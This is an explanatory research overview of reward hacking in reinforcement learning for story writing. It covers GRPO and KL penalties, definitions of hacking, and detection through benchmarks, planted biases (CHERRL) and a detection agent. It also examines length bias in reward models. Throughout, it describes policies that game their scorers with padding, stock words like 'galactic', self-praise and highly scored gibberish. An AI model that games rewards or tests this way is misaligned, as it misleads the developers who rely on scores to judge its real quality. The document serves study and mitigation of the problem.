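# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for creative writing: length, structure and judge preferences

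## How a language model is trained on rewards for writing

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a text, a scoring procedure gives the text a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method has advanced most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer or run a test. Several research groups now also apply it to stories, poems and essays. No program can check whether a story is good, so these groups substitute a model that predicts which of two texts people would prefer, or a language model that grades the text against some standard.

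The reward only approximates the quality of writing, so a model trained on it for long enough can produce text whose score overstates its quality. This is called reward hacking. An exploit is a feature that raises the score without improving the writing, such as padding or the same twist in every story.

### From a prompt to a score

The model in training is called the policy, and each text it writes during training is a rollout. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, for example, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) further trained a released model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 12,414 story prompts from LitBench, a dataset of prompts and human preferences between stories. At each step, the policy received 32 prompts and wrote 16 stories for each, which differed because the model picks each word partly at random. A scorer then rated all 512 stories. The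 run lasted 200 steps and produced about 100,000 stories, far more than any panel of readers could mark.

Their scorer was a scalar reward model, the kind that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe as the mainstream choice for tasks without checkable answers. It is a language model whose output is a single number $r(x, y)$ for a text $y$ written to a prompt $x$. Developers train it on pairs of texts in which a person has marked one as better, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a reader prefers the text $y^+$ to the text $y^-$:

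$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible. The probability that one story is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring story a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score of 5.5 has no meaning on its own.

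A general language model can also judge stories using a rubric, a written list of criteria that it receives along with each story. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Its rubric has six merits, such as character depth and narrative arc, worth up to 100 points in total; ten faults that can deduct up to 151; and an open-ended bonus and penalty of up to 8 points each. The raw score is the merits plus the bonus, minus the faults and the penalty, and this score is divided by the maximum of 108. Developers can see from the marks which dimension changed, and they don't need to train a reward model. But the rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. The researchers added the fault "overwrought language" after they saw that models trained towards the merits produced consistently purple prose.

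A pairwise judge compares two texts and reports which is better. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained one on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters. Their judge is a generative reward model, which is trained to provide rewards and writes a critique before giving its verdict. The training algorithm needs a number for each story rather than a verdict on a pair. Jia and colleagues therefore pick one story at random from each group of rollouts and compare every story in the group with it. A story that wins gets +1 and any other gets −1.

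### From scores to an update

Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, or a variant of it. Earlier methods kept a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average score of the group as the expectation instead, which saves memory, though as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out it also calls for many more samples per prompt. The distance of a rollout's reward from that average is its advantage. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the simpler version is

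$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

and the original version divides the same quantity by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take two prompts with four stories each. The scores here are invented.

| Story | Prompt 1: score | Advantage | Divided by std (1.27) | Prompt 2: score | Advantage | Divided by std (0.07) |
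|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.5 | −1.18 | 3.4 | −0.1 | −1.41 |
| B | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.39 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.57 | 3.6 | +0.1 | +1.41 |

The update makes story D more probable under both prompts and story A less probable. Story C's reward under Prompt 1 equals the average, so it has no effect. Without the division, Prompt 2 has little effect because its best story has an advantage of 0.1, compared with 2.0 for the best story of Prompt 1. With the division, the two stories affect the update almost equally. Yet the best and worst stories of Prompt 2 are only 0.2 apart, and under the Bradley-Terry formula that gap means only 55% of readers would choose the better one.

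*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this reweighting as a bias in GRPO and proposes a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division. Its argument concerns mathematics, where groups with a small spread are mostly questions that are too easy or too hard. The problem seems worse in writing to the extent that a small spread is just noise in the scorer, because the division then turns that noise into a full-strength update. Rajendhran and colleagues use the division, but Baldo and colleagues do not. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. DAPO, another variant, discards such groups. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) treat all three methods as different ways of handling the group's standard deviation.

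In *DeepSeekMath*, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage. Suppose story D under Prompt 1 has a fine last scene and three unnecessary paragraphs about the weather. The update makes both more likely. Over thousands of groups, the effect on weather paragraphs partly cancels out, because they also appear in low-scoring stories. But training still reinforces any feature that regularly accompanies a high score, whether or not it makes the story good, and this can be enough to start an exploit.

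Two devices keep the policy from moving too far. GRPO clips the update, so that once a token's probability has shifted by more than a set fraction since the policy wrote the rollout, shifting it further in the same direction brings no gain. That limits a single update. The limit on the whole run is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With it, training maximises

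$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start) and $\beta$ sets the strength. The divergence is the average, over the texts that the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text is under the policy than under the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$.

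The penalty is used because a learned reward model is accurate mainly on the kind of text it trained on, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains, and that text usually comes from a model close to the starting model. This concern doesn't apply when a rule checks the answer, and many mathematics runs drop the penalty. Some writing runs also drop it, including runs in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) that set $\beta = 0$ and load no reference model.

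Suppose the starting model uses a certain stock opening in one story out of a hundred, and the policy comes to use it in every story, with nothing else changed. The KL divergence is then the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, for the whole story. At $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty subtracts 0.18 points of reward, so using the opening increases the total reward if the scorer adds more than that for it. A real improvement that changed the probability by the same amount would receive the same penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can guarantee a gain in true quality, and that the penalty can be smaller when the score tracks quality more closely. They recommend a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes formerly rare behaviour far more heavily. For the stock opening, it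 is 99, compared with 4.6 for the KL divergence. In their experiments in four realistic settings, including language models trained on human preferences, it prevented reward hacking better than the KL penalty.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a scorer is hackable if it can rank one policy above another that has higher true quality. The paper also shows that, apart from trivial cases, every scorer is hackable when all possible policies are considered. Any practical scorer of stories is therefore hackable, but this result doesn't help anyone decide whether a given training run went wrong.

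Laidlaw and colleagues tie the definition to a starting policy. Their scorer must correlate with true quality on what the starting policy writes. Hacking has then occurred if the policy that comes out of optimisation has lower true quality than the starting policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes that condition as

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

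with $J_r$ for average true quality and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ for the policy that is best according to the scorer $\tilde r$. The requirement of correlation rules out a scorer that was never any good, such as one that pays for bad prose outright. The threshold rules out results that are merely mediocre.

For writing, the threshold is arguably too lenient. A policy might improve for fifty steps, lose half the gain to exploits over the next hundred, and still finish above where it began. Baldo and colleagues use a wider description that covers this case, in which the policy raises the score "without improving response quality, or even while degrading it". This is the usual meaning of "reward hacking" in work on language models.

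Reward hacking is different from ordinary poor writing. If a small model writes flat dialogue and gets a low score for it, the model is weak and the score is accurate. Flat dialogue is evidence of hacking only if its score rises during training while the dialogue stays flat.

A preference for a style is harder to separate from reward hacking. The project on classic authorial style trained a separate policy for each of four authors and rewarded each policy for sounding like its author, so a rising style score was the intended result. It would be hacking if the score rose because the policy had picked up a few tics that the style scorer detects, while a reader who knows the author heard no resemblance. Similarly, if readers like lush description and the reward model has learned this from their choices, lusher stories give readers what they want, even though nobody specified that taste.

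Readers express such preferences one pair at a time. Baldo and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins with "Okay", which is harmless once but not when most replies begin that way. Similarly, a reader who chooses a story with a surprising last line has not asked for one in every story, but a reward model that scores each story alone can't account for how often such endings appear. Whether something is a style or an exploit therefore depends on the policy's whole output, and often can't be determined from a single story.

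### Why creative writing is exposed

In mathematics, the reward can be a one-line rule that gives 1 if the text contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A policy can still exploit this rule by guessing, but a wrong answer will not count as right. A story has no correct answer to compare it with. Jia and colleagues quote a Chinese saying that there is no absolute first place in the literary arts.

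Human assessors of creative writing also tend to have low agreement with one another, according to earlier research cited by Li and colleagues. This limits how accurate any scorer can be, though by an unknown amount, since a model that predicts preferences can't be right about a pair on which readers split evenly. Jia and colleagues tested five scorers on 1,036 pairs of Chinese creative and cultural writing, and the scorers picked the preferred text between 53% and 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same five reached 84% to 95% on RewardBench, a general test covering chat, reasoning and safety. They still reached 80% to 91% on the Chinese part of a multilingual version, so language doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues' judge agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time on a different set of 500 pairs.

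A scorer's low accuracy does not necessarily lead to hacking. Random errors would mostly cancel over thousands of groups and only slow training. The damage comes from errors that consistently go in the same direction, especially errors on unusual texts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation moves a policy towards kinds of text that were scarce in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

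An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how training can make a reward model's rare error common. Suppose the starting model writes one story in a thousand entirely in one-sentence paragraphs, and the reward model scores these stories far too high because its training data contained almost none. A test set of 500 pairs would contain about one such story, too few to noticeably affect the measured accuracy. A training run with 512 rollouts per step would produce one roughly every two steps. Each time, the story scores higher than the rest of its group, gets a large positive advantage and becomes more likely. After enough steps such stories are common, and the accuracy that the developers measured at the start no longer describes how the reward model performs on what the policy writes.

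Rajendhran and colleagues say one reason they avoid trained reward models is that these can become outdated as rollouts drift away from the training data. *DeepSeekMath* tried retraining the reward model on the policy's own recent outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Rule-based checks of mathematical answers supplied the new labels, but retraining a reward model for stories requires collecting new preferences from readers.

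## How reward hacking is told apart from better writing

A rising reward is what a training run should produce, so the reward curve alone can't show whether the writing improved. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the difficulty as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score for a text, $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the text's real quality, $B$ is the part of the score that comes from the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking means that the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays level or falls. Developers see only $J$, so to detect reward hacking they need a second measurement whose biases differ from those of the training reward.

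### A rising reward and a falling benchmark

The usual second measurement is an external benchmark, a test of writing that plays no part in the reward. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and score each one on the benchmark. Following earlier work on learned rewards, Baldo and colleagues treat it as the sign of reward hacking when the benchmark score falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. When they trained a story-writing policy on the reward model alone, the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the last step, while the reward kept rising.

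A fall like this is good evidence of hacking, but it can have other causes. The benchmark may measure something different from the reward. In that run, the reward came from a model of Reddit users' votes and the benchmark score came from a rubric. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) read 50 pairs of the Reddit stories for *LitBench* and found that the preferred ones often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. A policy that learned to write better punchlines might please those readers and still lose marks under a rubric that rewards restraint. The best of several checkpoints also probably owes some of its score to luck with the judge, so part of any fall from the peak is regression to the mean.

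The test can also miss hacking. If a policy learns to write better dialogue but starts ending every story with a twist over the same fifty steps, its benchmark score may still go up. If the benchmark's judge shares the bias the policy exploits, the training and benchmark scores rise together.

### What the benchmarks measure

LitBench tests models that score stories rather than models that write them. Fein and colleagues took stories posted on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, paired those written to the same prompt, and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. They kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes, and pairs in which the vote counts differed by at least 25%. The preferred story also had to be the later post, so that its lead couldn't come from having been online longer. In 65% of these pairs the preferred story was the longer one, so they removed pairs until neither longer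 nor shorter stories were favoured. That left 43,827 pairs for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them.

The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit votes on 73% of the test pairs. Reward models trained on LitBench reached 78%, whether they gave a single score or named the better story. A model trained to write out its reasoning before its verdict reached only 72%. The general-purpose judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

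Those figures are for stories that people wrote. Fein and colleagues also generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and used their reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowd-workers compared each pair and chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, which is low for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. The team also tested its best reward model on five other sets of writing preferences, which mostly compare edited drafts of AI-written text. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would give 50%. A policy in training also produces machine-written text, so 78% probably overstates how well such a reward model can guide it. Baldo and colleagues used a LitBench reward model for their run.

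EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, the benchmark in that run, tests a policy by having it write a story for each of 32 prompts in three variants, 96 stories in all. A judge model marks every story from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. Nine of the criteria are faults, whose marks are reversed, so a 4 for a fault counts as 16. The benchmark score is the average over all criteria and stories, rescaled to 0–100. With so many criteria, a single fault has little effect on the score. If every story lost 6 marks on one criterion, the score would fall by only 1.4 points. The 4.1-point fall in Baldo and colleagues' run is equivalent to every story losing 6 marks on three criteria.

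The score also depends on which model judges the stories. Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, a third-party listing, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and describes a second stage that compares stories in pairs to compute a rating. Baldo and colleagues used the rubric stage with a different judge, GLM 5.2. Their scores can be used to compare checkpoints within their own runs, but not to compare those checkpoints with models ranked by the standard judge.

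WritingBench is broader, covering 6 domains and 100 subdomains that Fein and colleagues describe as professional and functional writing. Like EQ-Bench, it uses a language model to grade the texts.

### A top score for unreadable text

Jia and colleagues report a case in which the divergence test would have failed with WritingBench as the benchmark. They started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction training, and trained one policy with a scalar reward model and another, Writing-Zero, with their own pairwise judge. They also trained their own fine-tuned model in the same two ways, and called the pairwise-judge version Writing-R1. They scored all these models on WritingBench and an in-house test.

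| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base, before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base, trained on scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base, trained with pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model, before training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned, trained on scalar reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned, trained with pairwise judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

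The policy in the second row lapsed into gibberish early on and became largely unreadable. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of any model Jia and colleagues tested and above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. Anyone following only that benchmark would have seen a two-point gain and concluded that training was going well. Jia and colleagues strike through the 8.87 in their table because reward hacking may have inflated it.

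The in-house test ranked this policy well below Writing-Zero, but its scorer is a scalar reward model that the researchers trained themselves, using human annotations of earlier responses to the test's 211 queries. They report a strong positive correlation between its scores and human judgements but give no figure. The scorer also gave this policy, whose output is unreadable, more than twice the score of the starting model. Perhaps the starting model's answers were even worse, or perhaps the scorer gives some credit to unreadable text. If its scores measured true quality, the policy would have ended up better than it started, and the run wouldn't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The most convincing evidence of reward hacking in this case comes from the researchers' own reading of the output.

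### Other judges, human readers and counts

One way to check a benchmark result is to have a judge from another model family mark the same texts. This check is important for Baldo and colleagues' work because GLM 5.2 both marked the benchmark and wrote the penalties added to the reward in their second run. For a counselling task, they had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same conversations. The run with penalties finished ahead under all three judges, by 0.45, 0.46 and 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 6. For creative writing they report only GLM 5.2's marks, so the claim that penalties improved the stories lacks this check. This is less of a concern for the decline under the reward model alone, because GLM 5.2 had no part in training that policy.

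Checking with a second judge won't reveal a bias that both judges share. Even a judge that wasn't used in training can give undeserved marks. The WritingBench judge had no role in Jia and colleagues' training run, yet it gave the gibberish high marks.

In a blind comparison, people choose between two texts without knowing which model wrote which. This avoids biases peculiar to language models, but it is expensive, and detecting small differences takes many comparisons. Jia and colleagues had people compare Writing-R1 with other models on 166 items. Against the fine-tuned model it started from, Writing-R1 won 47 comparisons, tied 106 and lost 13, which is a clear improvement. Against the version trained on the scalar reward model, it won 28, tied 120 and lost 18. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so this is only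 weak evidence for the in-house test's result and against WritingBench's. The comparisons didn't include Writing-Zero or the unreadable policy.

Human readers can miss exploits too. Surge, a company whose platform supplies human raters, gives the example of a character who sits in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. It argues that casual users overlook such inconsistencies and reward impressive-looking prose, and it uses professional writers as judges for its benchmark. Surge has a commercial interest in this argument, though it seems plausible for long stories that people read quickly. Even a careful expert who sees one pair of stories at a time can't tell that a policy ends every story the same way.

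Counting words can help reveal reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues ran saved checkpoints on 971 prompts that the policy hadn't trained on and measured how often particular words appeared. By the end of training on the reward model alone, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A count like this is easy to run and needs no judge. But it only detects changes in the words researchers chose to count, so a policy that switched from "galactic" to "interstellar" would appear to have recovered. Counts also don't measure quality. For example, dialogue might become more common because the policy has learned to write scenes.

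### Planting a bias to see when hacking starts

All of these checks share a problem: in an ordinary training run nobody knows when hacking began, so there is nothing to test the checks against. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL, to supply that missing information. They add a known bias to the reward and record its contribution separately. The policy trains on

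$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\mathrm{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary judge's score against a rubric and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments the bonus $\alpha$ is 0.5. "Unbiased" only means that the researchers added no bonus to this score, and the first judge may have biases of its own. Two of the authors marked outputs from 24 training steps against the same rubrics, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

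Wang and colleagues planted four biases: a lexical bias towards certain words, a tone bias towards blessing phrases, a self-praise bias towards answers that praise themselves, and a format bias towards a fixed structure. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and health questions (HealthBench) rather than stories. They tested each bias separately on each dataset, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. They suggest that these features were so rare in those tasks that the model hardly ever produced one to be rewarded for.

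They locate the onset of hacking with two measurements. One is the average gap between the biased and unbiased scores. Since the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of all outputs receive it. The other is the share of top-scoring outputs that contain the planted feature, which they detect with fixed text patterns. The onset is the first step at which both measurements, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. No threshold is obviously correct, so they try 12 combinations, take the most common onset as the reference and report the full range. The onset marks when the policy starts to receive the bonus often, which may happen before the unbiased score falls.

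| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Reference onset (step) | Range | Detecting agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

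The odds ratio is meant to explain how easily the policy discovers a bias. It compares the odds of a feature appearing in successful answers (those with an unbiased score above 0.5) with its odds in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups. Self-praise has a ratio of 0.53, so its odds of appearing in a successful answer are about half its odds in an unsuccessful one. Wang and colleagues argue that if a feature tends to accompany good answers, training on the task makes it more common, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. If a feature tends to accompany bad answers, the bonus first has to outweigh their low scores.

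Within each task, a higher ratio goes with an earlier onset, but there are only three runs per task. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and say the relationship holds, but their figures don't clearly support this. With a bonus of 1.0, the format bias on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.95 and an onset at step 262, while the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.87, and a much earlier onset, at step 70. The order was also reversed with a bonus of 0.3. The theory could still be right, because different tasks may not be comparable and the format bias is harder to produce, but it has less support than the researchers claim.

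They explain a feature's exploitability, meaning how fast it spreads once the policy has found it, by how difficult the feature is to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, in 300 trials per bias, it succeeded every time for the lexical bias, 99% of the time for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% of the time for format. The training runs fit this pattern. On VerInstruct, the format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. On HealthBench, the lexical feature went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps. If the same holds for fiction, a stock phrase should spread much faster than a complicated plot device, and developers who check the benchmark only every fifty steps could miss the whole transition.

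CHERRL provides another example of a benchmark that missed hacking. On VerInstruct, the policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, while a policy trained without any planted bias scored 33.3. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the exploit happens to match the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge. WritingBench did better here than in Jia and colleagues' case, with scores of 3.9 for the self-praising policy and 4.4 for the other.

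The team used the known onsets to test the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It is given the prompts, outputs, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate bonus. When it succeeds, it compares early and late outputs, proposes a feature the policy may be exploiting, measures how common that feature is at several steps, and narrows down when it begins to spread. The estimates in the table above come from a version built on Qwen3.5-plus, which was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. Most of that error came from the format bias, where the feature spread gradually and the estimate still fell within the reference range. General coding agents with the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three outputs at each of 16 fixed steps and couldn't compare outputs across steps, missed the hacking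 in three of the six runs.

The agent costs about five cents per run, so developers could easily afford to use it alongside a benchmark. But it can misidentify an exploit even when it correctly detects when the exploit began. A version built on another model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench within one step of the reference but labelled the exploit a formatting template. All six test runs contained hacking, so the tests didn't measure how often the agent would raise false alarms on healthy runs. Each run also had only one planted bias, and most of these biases were obvious in the text, such as repeated use of the word "empower". The agent would have much less to count if a policy learned to give every story the same emotional arc.

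## Length: how it raises reward and how it is limited

Length is the easiest exploit to measure, because words can be counted, but it is harder to tell when a long text is an exploit. A 3,000-word story has room for scenes that a 600-word story must leave out, and some prompts ask for 3,000 words. Extra length is reward hacking only if it raises the score without improving the story or bringing it closer to what the prompt requested.

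Texts can get longer during training for two reasons. Reward models are trained on comparisons that the longer text won more than half the time, so they tend to give longer texts higher scores. The training algorithm can also encourage longer texts, even when the reward model doesn't score them higher.

### Reward models that learn to prefer longer text

Much of the early evidence dates from 2023. In *A Long Way To Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained reward models on three public preference datasets, then used each one to train LLaMA-7B, a small model, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO builds on. The texts were answers and chat replies of up to a few hundred tokens, not stories.

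| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of text | Answers to general questions | Answers to technical questions | Chat replies |
| Source of preferences | Human labels | Upvotes | Generated by a model |
| Pairs in which the longer text won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
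| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at unchanged length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The preference data favoured longer text only slightly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. On WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause of reward models' preference for length by recording how confident each model was on every training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. The pairs they confidently got right were mostly ones where people had preferred the longer text, and the pairs they confidently got wrong were mostly ones where people had preferred the shorter. A reward model that hasn't learned why people preferred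 one text to another can still beat chance by favouring the longer one, and length is easy to learn.

Training probably also pushes reward models for stories to favor length. In LitBench's Reddit pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time before balancing, more often than in any of these three datasets.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by grouping texts into 20-token length ranges and comparing scores before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among texts of similar length, so the policy had learned almost nothing that raised the reward except writing longer answers. On Stack, about half of the gain remained among texts of similar length. Those texts were already close to the maximum length for training, so the policy had less to gain from lengthening them.

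The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N} - 1\right|$$

The target length $N$ was between 120 and 200 tokens, depending on the dataset. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the trained policies with the starting models. The policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while those trained on the reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Training on length alone therefore reproduced nearly all of the apparent improvement.

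The simulated annotators' preference for longer text may explain part of this result, but not all of it. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the annotators preferred it in only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those of the policies trained on length. Training towards a moderate length seems to have made the answers more informative as well. Singhal and colleagues therefore don't claim that a preference for length is always a mistake. Their results are for a 7-billion-parameter model and short helpful answers, so we can't assume the percentages apply to current models writing fiction.

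### How GRPO treats long and short texts

The second cause lies in how GRPO divides a text's advantage among its tokens. The original version averages over the tokens of each text before it averages over the group, so a token in text $i$ counts with a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens. Take two bad stories that both have an advantage of −1. In a story of 500 tokens, each token gets −0.002. In a story of 2,000 tokens, each gets −0.0005, a quarter as much. The update discourages the wording of the long story less strongly, so over many steps bad writing can survive more easily at length. For good stories the effect runs the other way. With an advantage of +1, the tokens of the short story get four times as much encouragement as those of the long one.

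*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identified this bias in mathematical training, where researchers had often taken longer answers as a sign of deeper reasoning. It also found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, so the problem is older than GRPO. Dr. GRPO also drops this division, and the paper reports that wrong answers then stop growing longer. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained with a simplified method produced longer outputs when they learned from both right and wrong answers than when they learned from right answers alone, which offers some support for the explanation.

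Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of good and bad texts on length roughly cancel within a GRPO step. It finds a larger net effect in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole text. The effects may cancel more fully in writing than in mathematics, because a hard mathematical problem can produce seven wrong answers for every right one, while a reward model will usually score about half of a group of stories above the group's average.

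Giving every token the same weight does not reliably limit length either. A good 2,000-token story then has four times as much total influence on the update as an equally good 500-token story. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter reasoning model, attributes continuous growth in length to a loss of this kind. Answers kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model had answered correctly on its first attempt. This is hard to reconcile with the success that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports for Dr. GRPO, which also stops adjusting a token's weight for the length of its text. The two projects differ in many other ways, and neither trained on stories.

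For creative writing, the reward model's preference for longer texts is probably the larger problem. It raises their scores consistently across groups, whereas the bias in GRPO changes direction depending on whether a text scores above or below average.

### A writing reward that lengthened summaries

A reward can lengthen texts even when its criteria include conciseness. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that writes creatively without hallucinating, that is, without making claims its source document doesn't support. As a baseline, they trained Qwen3-4B on 3,000 creative-writing prompts with a writing reward alone. Their judge compared each text with a reference answer on helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and novelty.

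Yu and colleagues tracked length on document summaries, not stories. With the writing reward alone, the summaries grew steadily longer throughout training. They treat this as reward hacking through verbosity.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Creative-writing score | Summaries with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.95 | 7.34% |
| Writing reward only | 43.35 | 24.31% |
| Hallucination reward only | 9.74 | 0.72% |
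| Average of the two rewards | 28.83 | 3.73% |
| HARPO | 27.54 | 1.08% |

Longer summaries give a model more chances to make an unsupported claim. If every sentence had the same independent chance of containing one, summaries would have to become about 3.7 times as long for the hallucination rate to rise from 7.34% to 24.31%. If they grew by less, the sentences must also have become less reliable. On a question-answering test, however, the hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.29% to 2.66%.

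The increase in the creative-writing score is weaker evidence than it looks. The score comes from Arena-Hard-v2.0, which Yu and colleagues also used to train the writing side of their reward model, so the benchmark isn't fully external. A language model assigns the score and may also favor longer responses. The team used the same reward model for training and for counting hallucinations, and ran each experiment only once. They didn't report whether the stories got longer or whether readers liked them better.

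HARPO limits length indirectly. It gives a text the writing reward only if the reward model finds no hallucination in it, and it reduces the share of creative-writing prompts from 95% to 5% over the run. Length peaked after about step 60 and then stabilised. The creative-writing score ended well below that of the writing-only run, though some of the difference may have been credit for length.

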